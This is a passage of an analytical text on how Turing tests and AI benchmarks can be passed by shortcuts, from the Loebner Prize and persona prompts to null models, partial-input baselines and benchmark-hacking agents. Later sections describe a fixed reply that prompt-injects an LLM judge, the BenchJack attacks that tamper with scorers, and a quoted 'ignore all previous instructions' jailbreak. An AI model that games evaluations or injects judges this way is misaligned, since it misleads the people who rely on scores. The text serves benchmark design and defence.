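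Topics also have no clear boundaries. The referees and the committee debated whether a judge could ask about marmosets in the Washington zoo when the topic was Washington. During the contest, a judge asked Clay, whose topic was Shakespeare, why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". The question dismayed the referees, though it was arguably on topic. Clay answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare.

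An annual prize has to be awarded even if nobody can yet do the task. Shieber imagines a prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's lifetime, and awarded every year for the highest flight. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the aerofoil, so the next contestants build bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that flight has made little progress. Epstein had said much the same of AI after the 1991 contest. Leonardo's studies of anatomy and the flight of birds mattered in the long run but would not have won the prize.

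The springs are a causal failure, in the previous section's terms, because they raise the measured height without bringing anyone closer to flying. The story also illustrates how an annual contest can steer effort away from work that would eventually succeed but doesn't immediately raise the score.

Shieber also gave a real example, the Message Understanding Conferences, which were sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA and tested how well programs could process the content of written messages. Researchers had spent years designing these tests, but from one conference to the next, entrants used less and less sophisticated language processing and relied more on spotting keywords and matching templates, because those methods suited the restricted task. Shieber concluded that behavioural tests of intelligence are "either too hard for a prize or too rewarding of incidentals".

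The example only partly supports Shieber. Someone who only wants certain facts from a pile of messages has no reason to mind if a program finds them by keyword. Keyword matching becomes a shortcut when people treat the score as evidence of understanding. The dilemma also depends on the technology available. Shieber was writing about tests restricted enough for the technology of the early 1990s, and his argument does not rule out a good test later.

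In place of the contest, he proposed a prize modeled on the Nobel. A committee of eminent people from several fields would reward particular discoveries that contributed to Turing's goal, even if they gave no advantage in a present-day Turing test. Specialists would check the technical claims first, and the committee would make no award in years without a deserving result. Such a prize wouldn't reward tricks that win a contest without advancing its goal. But it would rely on the committee's beliefs about which ideas are promising, much as the contest relied on the judges' beliefs about what is human. It also wouldn't measure how capable a given system is.

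### The organisers' defences

Epstein said that the committee had changed the Turing test as Turing would have if he were alive, and the organisers were confident that a system would pass within 10 to 20 years. Loebner replied to Shieber in 1994. In the line that Hutchens quotes, Loebner wrote that the contest would advance AI and measure the state of the art.

Dennett's defence was more modest. He did not expect the prize to teach much about AI for a long time, but he thought it would meanwhile reveal something about social psychology. He kept to this view in his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008), crediting the contests, and the arguments about them, with producing important and unexpected observations.

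He was in an awkward position because he had warned in 1985 that tacit limits on judges' questions often lead people to overestimate programs drastically, and the ban on trickery was an explicit limit of that sort. Shieber also doubted that a contest without experimental controls could support firm conclusions about psychology. Still, the most informative result of 1991 may well be the one about Clay, which suggests that some judges already saw too much knowledge as a sign of a machine.

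### Winning after the topic limits went

The 1995 contest was a test of Loebner's claim that the competition measured the state of the art. That year the organisers dropped the topic limits and let judges ask trick questions or type gibberish. According to Hutchens, the programs did considerably worse than before. But all the judges that year worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists, so their experience may explain the drop as much as the new rules do.

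Thomas Whalen had won in 1994, under the old rules, with a system designed to answer questions about a particular subject. For the open contest, he invented a character who could plausibly know very little, a barely literate university cleaner who read no newspapers and missed prime-time television because he worked nights. The cleaner had a story about a boss who suspected him of stealing a radio, and Whalen prepared answers to the questions he hoped it would prompt.

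Whalen's program did well when judges asked about the story, but they usually preferred to raise other subjects, and then it often gave replies like "Huh?" and "Beats me." Whalen observed afterwards that judges had little patience with "I don't know" and were more comfortable with replies that didn't follow from what they had said. He refused to use such replies, but Weintraub's program used them constantly and won. Hutchens considered Whalen's approach more sophisticated, so in at least this case the ranking was a poor guide to the state of the art.

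Jason Hutchens, an Australian programmer, set out to show how little it took to win. He gave himself one month, February 1996, to write a program called HeX, and began by studying the transcripts of all the earlier contests. He found that programs most often gave themselves away by repeating themselves word for word, and that long replies seemed more human than short ones. He had also read an article by a human participant in the 1994 contest who had seemed the most human of all and attributed this to being irritable and rude.

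HeX tried a series of methods in a fixed order:

1. It looked for keywords in the judge's sentence and gave a prepared reply that it had not yet used.
2. If it had none, it checked for common tricks, such as arithmetic questions or nonsense words, and answered with a prepared joke.
3. If it found no trick, a second program called MegaHAL generated a sentence, which HeX used if it met certain criteria, such as containing at least two keywords.
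4. If that failed too, HeX inserted part of the judge's sentence into one of hundreds of templates. "What is a glooble?" might produce "I don't know what a glooble is".

When its earlier options had failed, HeX accused the judge of bad grammar. Judges could watch the messages appear letter by letter, so HeX also had to imitate human typing speed, pauses and spelling mistakes. MegaHAL picked each word according to how often it had followed the previous two words in a body of text, which included transcripts of earlier contests. Today's language models also generate text by predicting what comes next, but MegaHAL's method was far cruder.

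HeX won the 1996 contest. Its builder, Hutchens, explained how it earned its score, which outsiders usually have to infer. He had fitted the program to past judges, much as a developer might tune a system to a public test. His second step was to prepare answers to trick questions that judges had used before, even though the organisers had allowed such questions in order to expose programs.

The Loebner Prize continued until 2019. Conversations lasted between 5 and 25 minutes over the years, and no program ever won the gold medal or the silver, which required fooling half of the judges (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025, *A Rigorous Turing Test*).

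### Eugene Goostman

In 2014 the organisers of another contest, marking the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed his test. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, and 33% of the judges took it for a human.

The character's age explained the gaps in his knowledge, and his nationality explained his odd English. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4", and it gave the same answer about an ant. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that the character may have made the judges more tolerant of such limitations.

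The announcement also relied on the wrong pass mark. The 30% threshold, which Goostman slightly exceeded, comes from Turing's prediction that by about the year 2000 interrogators would have no more than a 70% chance of being right. His criterion instead compares how often interrogators are wrong about the machine with how often they are wrong when the game is played between a man and a woman. Goostman's judges were right two times in three, which is better than guessing. They also had little evidence, because the five minutes covered two conversations at once. One judge estimated that this left time for four or five exchanges with each partner.

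A mark of 30% is not far above what ELIZA can achieve. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online test in which each interrogator talked to a single partner. ELIZA passed in 22% of its games and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 20%. GPT-4 reached 49.7% with the best prompt they tried. Human participants passed in only 66%, so interrogators mistook a real person for a machine about a third of the time. Dissatisfaction with such contests had already led some researchers to propose other tests, such as Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a pronoun refers to.

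### Language models with and without a persona

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first circulated in 2025, reports a later test that was closer to Turing's. Each interrogator talked to a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and analysed 1,023 games.

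Some models received a minimal prompt with instructions to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human, along with background such as the rules and recent news. Others also received instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the program over the person.

| System | Minimal prompt | With the persona |
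|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA, which takes no prompt | 23% | not applicable |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human significantly more often than the humans did. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. Jones and Bergen had chosen the models and the persona after trying several of each, but measured these rates in new games, so the selection should not have inflated them.

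The interrogators rarely tested what Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited language style as the reason for their verdicts. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. The 1991 Loebner Prize rules would have forbidden both. Jones and Bergen point out that interrogators who used these tactics may have been more skilful in general, so the association does not prove that the tactics work.

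Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, which suggests that the reasoning that had failed with Clay was now fairly sound. But judges' assumptions about machines could still mislead them. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and extended the conversations from five minutes to exactly 15. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56%, both with the persona, against 17% for ELIZA. The result therefore held in longer conversations, but the replication included no model without the persona, so it doesn't show how much the persona contributed.

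Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result with GPT-4-Turbo, an older model. They ran 37 games with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and the model fooled the interrogator in only one. To follow Turing's own criterion, they also ran 37 games between a man and a woman. The man fooled the interrogator in 21 of these, so GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by that standard.

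The researchers suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes, but in their own data the length of a game did not significantly predict whether the interrogator was right, and Jones and Bergen's models still passed at 15 minutes. The model and the prompt are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to pose as a student at the university but to answer in formal language, which interrogators who judge by style may well have found suspicious. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle the matter.

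In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups in which everyone was both judge and respondent, and participants still sometimes took models for humans. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Segersven and Henttonen ran a test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They predicted that the model would fail because it has presumably seen much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. This result is consistent with guessing, but 36 games are too few to rule out that the judges could be right 60% of the time.

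The Finnish judges had to explain each verdict, so the study also shows which clues misled them. They cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 cases, and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. The model had usually written the more colloquial answer. In earlier games where people imitated members of another group, language had been the most reliable clue.

### Is a persona a trick or part of the ability?

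Whether the persona prompt is a trick depends on what a pass is supposed to show. If the question is whether a model could pass for a person in an online chat, taking on a character is part of the ability, and it would work just as well for a swindler using the same prompt outside the test. But if a pass is supposed to be evidence of intelligence, the persona is a problem. GPT-4.5 was the same model with the same knowledge under both prompts, yet its score doubled with the persona, and that 37-point increase cannot reflect a difference in intelligence.

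Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona does not undermine the pass. Every AI system needs instructions, including ELIZA, whose rules a person wrote. A language model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as saying that it is an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave this way without a prompt, which would hardly change what the result means. These are good reasons not to regard prompting as cheating, but they do not make the test a measure of intelligence, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that it measures humanlikeness. They also find it significant that the models, even when told they were taking a Turing test, could not work out how to seem human without further instructions.

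In the Finnish study, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt for a credible imitator, rather than writing a persona themselves. It proposed a Finn between 18 and 35 who writes short, sometimes incomplete sentences, forgets details, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. So at least one recent model could devise a suitable character when asked, which makes it harder to credit researchers for the performance. However, the researchers did add an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, and they ran no games without the persona for comparison.

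Jones and Bergen also consider whether the persona works through superficial tricks, such as slang that people don't expect from a machine. They accept that style matters but argue that it can't be enough, because judges compare the model with a real person in every game, and it has to seem more human than half of those people. But this comparison helps only if judges attend to something that people have and the model lacks. Judges who go by style will prefer a model that writes casually to a person who writes carefully, as the Finnish judges often did. Jones and Bergen come close to conceding this when they suggest that the human participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Testing this would show how much of the model's lead came from the role.

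The persona only partly repeats Goostman's trick, however. Goostman's persona excused its failure to answer easy questions, whereas a model like GPT-4.5 can answer most of what an interrogator asks, and its persona gives it a reason not to answer too well. Temtsin and colleagues do see a resemblance to Goostman in an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, whose prompt described a young and sassy character who was not very knowledgeable and bad at maths. Such a character can hide both mistakes and unusual competence, and a pass does not show which it hid.

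A test can reveal more if the machine isn't free to choose a convenient character. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had a language model imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's personal messages, while friends and colleagues acted as interrogators. When the model competed with a friend who was imitating the same researcher, interrogators chose the model in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the actual researcher, they chose the researcher in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat both as only suggestive. They also gave every conversation a set topic, partly to prevent questions that would have made the game trivial, such as what birthday present the interrogator had given the researcher.

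## Scores won by systems that cannot have the ability

Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s that nobody expects to converse like a person, as a baseline in their Turing tests. It passed 23% of the time, and a language model that passes no more often has shown very little. Researchers apply the same idea to benchmarks by scoring a system that lacks something the task requires. They treat its score as the part of the total that a system can get without the ability.

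That score also needs to be compared with what guessing would get. A coin toss gets 50% on yes-or-no questions, and always giving the most common answer may get more. Only a score above both of these levels suggests that the questions contain a more specific clue.

### Half of a sentence pair

An influential early case comes from natural language inference, in which a system reads one sentence, the premise, and must say whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is then definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", but someone who sees only the hypothesis has no sound basis for choosing that label.

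The best-known benchmark for this task is SNLI, a set of 570,000 English sentence pairs. Its makers showed paid online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. This is a partial-input baseline, a system that sees too little of each question to solve it properly. It labelled 67.0% of the test questions correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar benchmark with more varied texts, the classifier got 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

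The clues came from the workers' habits. The table shows three hypotheses that workers wrote for the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| Correct label | Hypothesis | Words that often give this label away |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | animal, instrument, outdoors, least |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | sad, tall, favorite, because |
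| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | nobody, no, sleeping, cat |

Workers could quickly write a true sentence by replacing a specific word in the caption with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a sentence that might be true, they often added a motive or a description. For a false one, they used a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Many captions were about dogs, which is probably why cats appeared in the false sentences.

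Gururangan and colleagues found these words by calculating the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The fraction is how often a word and a label occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions but 90% of those containing a certain word are, the fraction is 0.9 / (1/3) = 2.7. None of the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of them, so the classifier had to combine many weak clues. Length was another clue. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

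The people who wrote the sentences may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions, where a worked example turned the two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Checking the pairs one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because each has the right label and the pattern appears only across thousands of them.

Classifiers can also predict labels from the hypothesis alone when a language model writes the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that two classifiers trained on SNLI hypotheses correctly labelled 82% and 88% of a set written by GPT-4, compared with 64% and 72% of SNLI's own test questions. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain much the same patterns as those written by people, but more consistently.

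Gururangan and colleagues then tested how much the leading systems of the time relied on the clues. They called a test question "easy" if their classifier answered it correctly and "hard" if it did not. The best of three systems scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on the clues. The drop is consistent with that, but the easy questions may also be easier for a system that reads both sentences, since the word "nobody" often makes a contradiction obvious. The system also answered nearly three quarters of the hard questions correctly, all of which the classifier got wrong by definition.

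The 19.5-point gap between the system's 86.5 and the classifier's 67.0 also doesn't measure the system's ability. The system may have reasoned properly about many of the questions that the classifier guessed correctly, and it may have used clues that the classifier was too simple to find.

### Options without the question

Multiple-choice benchmarks allow a similar test, in which the system sees the possible answers but not the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave this test to four language models on three widely used benchmarks, ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. The models had no special training for it and saw only 5 to 25 examples in the prompt. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, they scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. The largest gain over that baseline was on HellaSwag, where Meta's LLaMA-2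 chose the right option 58.5% of the time, 33 percentage points above it. HellaSwag is also the only one of the three in which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the difference in style may have helped.

The researchers tested several explanations. If the models had memorised the tests, they should have been able to give the letter of the correct answer even when all four options were blank or identical. They beat the baseline only once, and by a small margin. However, this check would miss a model that had memorised the questions with the options in another order. On ARC and MMLU, the models also did worse when they had to judge each option separately, which suggests that they compare the options with one another. If only one of the four options is an even number, for example, a model could guess that it is the answer.

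One explanation is that models can sometimes work out the missing question. Balepur and colleagues asked each model to invent a question that fitted the options and then answer it, and this worked about as well as choosing an answer directly. They examined 43 cases from ARC in which LLaMA-2 had invented an answerable question and reached the correct answer. In 42% of them, the invented question meant the same as the original.

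They therefore warn against dismissing every such success as a superficial trick. Reconstructing a question from its answers does take reasoning. But it is still a shortcut if the score is supposed to measure knowledge of science, because people who ask a model a science question do not usually supply four answers that include the right one.

### Pictures nobody showed the model

Benchmarks of visual understanding ask questions about an image or a video, so the obvious control is to ask the same questions without it. Researchers have done this since the early visual question-answering datasets of the 2010s. This control matters more now because modern language models can answer many questions from general knowledge. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions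 in MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, without seeing the images.

Brown and colleagues distinguish knowledge about the world from patterns in the test. A model that knows how tall refrigerators usually are can estimate the height of one in a video without looking at it. Other answers are predictable only because of how the benchmark was built. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. In CV-Bench, which includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that involve one.

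To separate the two, they divided each test into five parts. They trained a small text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four parts and scored it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had scored every question. The improvement over the same model without this training shows how much of the test a model can answer from the test's own patterns.

| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | Text-only score after training on the rest of the test |
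|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

On MMMU the training made almost no difference, so GPT-4o's 52.3% probably came from knowledge. The method also finds weaknesses that testing a model without the image misses. Before training, the model scored about 25% on both MMStar, whose makers selected questions that need the image, and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

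Developers do not normally train a model on a test's own answers, but many train on similar questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Because the model could gain nearly as much without seeing anything, the 20.4-point rise alone does not show that it became much better at spatial reasoning. The results also do not prove that the model ignored the video when it had one.

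Stronger models do well without images too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six benchmarks without the images, and didn't tell the models that the images were missing. The models often described the missing image in detail and reasoned from that description, which is the "mirage" of the title. On average they kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images.

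That figure is not adjusted for guessing. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues also write that, in every case, the models' accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them, but their own counts include exceptions. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions about microscope images without seeing them, or 32%, and the images added another 37 points.

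The wording of the test also affects scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generally did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Benchmark makers often use that instruction to find questions that don't need the image, so they may miss some of them.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions from ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On the hidden test, it scored higher than every leading multimodal model and beat radiologists by more than 10 points on average. The base model came out a year before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the answers. The comparison with radiologists was uneven, because the model had been trained on half a million of the benchmark's questions and the radiologists had not studied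 them for patterns. But the result shows that a system could top this ranking without access to the X-rays.

To repair the benchmarks, the same team proposed removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On three benchmarks this left only 23–26% of the questions, and on two of them it changed the models' ranking. Luck accounts for part of the loss, so the loss overstates the problem. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Guessing alone would therefore have removed about half of the questions on the two benchmarks with five options, even if the text contained no clues. The actual loss was about three quarters, well above what luck would produce.

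### When the commonest answer does the work

A system can score well without images by giving the most common answer, even if the questions contain no hidden clues. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight freely available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical language model that received only the text scored 55.3%, beating two systems that received the images, but answering "No" every time would have scored 52.0%.

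In one part of the test, with 452 questions, the patient always had the condition named in the question, so the correct answer was always "Yes". The text-only model scored 91.8% there, higher than all the multimodal systems that used the images, because it answers "Yes" to nearly every question of this type. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy on true "Yes" cases and on true "No" cases, so any constant answer gets 50%. On all the questions about whether a condition was present, the text-only model's balanced accuracy was 49.4%.

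Some medical benchmarks do need their images. *MedRealMM* (2026) uses cases from Chinese online consultations, chosen because the patient's photos mattered to the doctor's next reply. The leading models scored between 23.2 and 35.1 on the text alone, and the images added 14 to 20 points. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of the image varied widely across ten kinds of material, from X-rays and documents to video. It raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points in one domain and by 77.3 in another. A result from one visual benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the next, and each needs its own check. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish visual benchmark, includes two such checks, one without the image and one without the question.

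Ahmed and colleagues also explain why ordinary training may produce models that ignore images. Training usually rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer, and let *H* stand for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The best possible model that ignores the image then has a higher training loss than the best one that uses it, by exactly

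*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

A model that ignores the image loses the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the text leaves both answers equally likely, the loss is one bit per question. If the text makes one answer 95% likely, the loss is only about 0.29 bits. A model therefore loses less by ignoring the image when the text makes the answers more predictable.

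Even a small penalty favours a model that looks at the image. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the language part of a model starts out so well trained that it accounts for most answers first, leaving the visual part little to learn from. This is a reason to expect exploitation, but it takes an experiment to show whether it happened in a particular model.

### An agent that does nothing

Agents carry out tasks over many steps, so the simplest system that cannot have the ability is one that takes no steps. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how well an agent serves a simulated customer, such as an airline passenger. The agent can look up and change bookings and must follow the company's rules. The scorer mainly compares the booking database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in.

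In some airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a ticket that does not allow one. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can also pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

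The airline tasks can reasonably include forbidden requests, because a real airline agent has to turn them down, but this scorer gives the same score to a justified refusal and to silence. Zhu and colleagues say that a task is valid if an agent can solve it if, and only if, it has the ability in question. The airline tasks fail this condition because an agent can solve them without the ability.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives scores for 14 models on 50 airline tasks, and several did worse than the silent agent. GPT-5 passed 30%, OpenAI's o3 passed 20% and DeepSeek R1 passed 10%. If these are the same 50 tasks, the silent agent would have passed 19 of them (38%). R1 passed only 5, so it hardly benefited from the flaw. It must have failed at least 14 tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing, presumably because it made changes that it should have refused.

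The best model on that list, Claude Opus 4.1, passed 27 tasks (54%). Those could include all 19 of the tasks that a silent baseline passes, or none of them, since the other 31 tasks required some action. Neither the model's score nor the baseline's shows how many of the 19 the model passed.

A system that reads nothing can also do well on tests of how models judge agents. In some benchmarks, the model is given the record of a failed run and must identify the step where it went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that naming the last step every time is almost always correct on some of these benchmarks. The researchers replayed failed τ-bench runs and could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of them. In the rest, the official answer is a convention, usually the point where the agent gave up. On failures with a confirmed decisive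 step, knowing the typical position of the answer was hardly better than guessing.

### A fixed reply that beats GPT-4

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model as the judge. The judge reads an instruction and two answers, one from the model being tested and one from a reference model, and picks the better answer. The score is the percentage of 805 comparisons that the tested model wins. In 2024, both the judge and the reference model were versions of GPT-4.

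Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested "null models", which give the same reply to every instruction. The first replies, which praised themselves or told the judge to choose them, won less than 1% of the comparisons. A later reply imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, so the judge misread it as part of the material to be compared. This reply won 76.8% of the comparisons. Adding opening text found by an automated search raised its win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model.

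They developed the extra text on a different public set of instructions, so they did not need to see AlpacaEval's. Similar replies scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best real model scored 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best real model scored 8.96.

Judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates for length to keep systems from scoring higher just by writing more. The fixed reply was short, and the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

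These results show that a dishonest contestant could have won, but they give no reason to suspect the models that were then ranked highest. Nobody would come up with Zheng and colleagues' reply by accident, whereas any classifier that learns from SNLI's hypotheses will find the giveaway words, even if its developer has never heard of them. Anyone who read the reply would also see that it answers nothing, though Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined cheat could use a language model to write replies that are harder to spot.

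### Attacks on the scorers of agent tests

Agents can run programs and change files, so they can attack more of a benchmark than a judge's instructions. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent can score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, set out to find such weaknesses automatically.

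They first studied reported cases of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the intended task, and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the scoring |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers |
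| Remote code execution | The scorer runs something that the agent wrote |
| Prompt injection | A language model that acts as judge treats the agent's output as instructions |
| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts any text that contains the expected words |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scorer checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer relies on results that the agent could have altered |
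| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require |

They then built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then searches for flaws of the eight kinds with the help of programs that scan code for known risks. Finally, it builds an attack and keeps improving it. The attack has to start the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a model under test. Otherwise the results would mean little, since anyone who controls the computer can write down a perfect score.

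Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten agent benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, desktop computing and other work, with between 17 and 5,030 tasks each. BenchJack produced a working attack on every one. Nine of the attacks, including those on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench (a test of command-line work), got nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. The attack on AgentBench, which combines quite different kinds of task, scored less than 90%.

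BenchJack also reported 219 flaws. They range from trivial to fatal, and some are harmless without another flaw, so the working attacks are better evidence than the number of flaws. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The most damaging classes were isolation failure and misplaced trust in the agent's output, because one attack exploiting either works on every task without the agent having to read any of them. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the tests run in the same environment as the agent's patch, so a patch can tamper with the reported results.

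A high attack score here does not measure how much of a real model's score is undeserved. An agent that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified by solving the tasks gains nothing from the flaw. But BenchJack is an ordinary coding agent with good instructions, so other agents could plausibly find the same flaws, and some have exploited similar ones in real tests.

### Repairing the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the flaws and ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped nearly all of the original attacks, but BenchJack usually found new ones. The share of tasks it could beat fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

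The benchmarks that stayed secure were designed from the start to keep the agent and the scorer separate, and their scorers read results in a strict format. Where the agent and the scorer share a process or an environment, each repair blocks one exploit but leaves others open. Separating them would mean rebuilding the benchmark.

The researchers continued with the four benchmarks that had responded best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. After up to three rounds of repair and attack, BenchJack could beat fewer than 10% of the tasks in each. It could beat none in WebArena, a test of web browsing, or OSWorld, a test of desktop computing.

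Zero means that this attacker found nothing more. Anthropic's Claude Code powered both the attacker and the repairer, so they may share blind spots, and a stronger attacker or a patient person might still get through. The experiment still supports attacking a benchmark repeatedly before release, because a single round of repairs would have looked successful to anyone who only reran the old attack. Wang and colleagues also turned the eight classes into a checklist for designers, which includes running an agent that gives empty responses on every task.

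### Clues that a baseline misses

A test has a shortcut if an incapable system does well on it, and may still have one if the system does badly. If Zheng and colleagues had stopped after testing their persuasive replies, which won less than 1% of comparisons, they would have thought AlpacaEval's judge was safe.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an artificial version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the pair gave away the label. For example, A and B meant entailment, A and D meant neutral, and A and F meant contradiction. Neither word reveals the label on its own, so a system that sees only one sentence learns nothing from the code words, but a system that sees both can get a perfect score without understanding either sentence.

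They also found a milder case in the real SNLI. A modern classifier got 70.1% of the questions right from the hypothesis alone, 74.6% when they added just the last noun of the premise, and 88.3% with the full premise. Adding the noun solved 15% of the questions the classifier had missed. One of those had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera". A person would not call that a contradiction, but children near cameras in SNLI's photo captions are usually smiling, and the classifier had apparently learned this.

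The same problem affects benchmarks that use weak systems to filter their questions. SWAG, a test in which a system picks the most likely continuation of a scene, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of simple classifiers, some of which saw only part of each question. BERT, a stronger language model that saw the whole question, then solved the test easily. Feng and colleagues suggest that such filtering can produce questions just hard enough to defeat the filter. Each baseline checks for one kind of shortcut, and nobody can list all the kinds in advance.

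### Models that could ignore the context but don't

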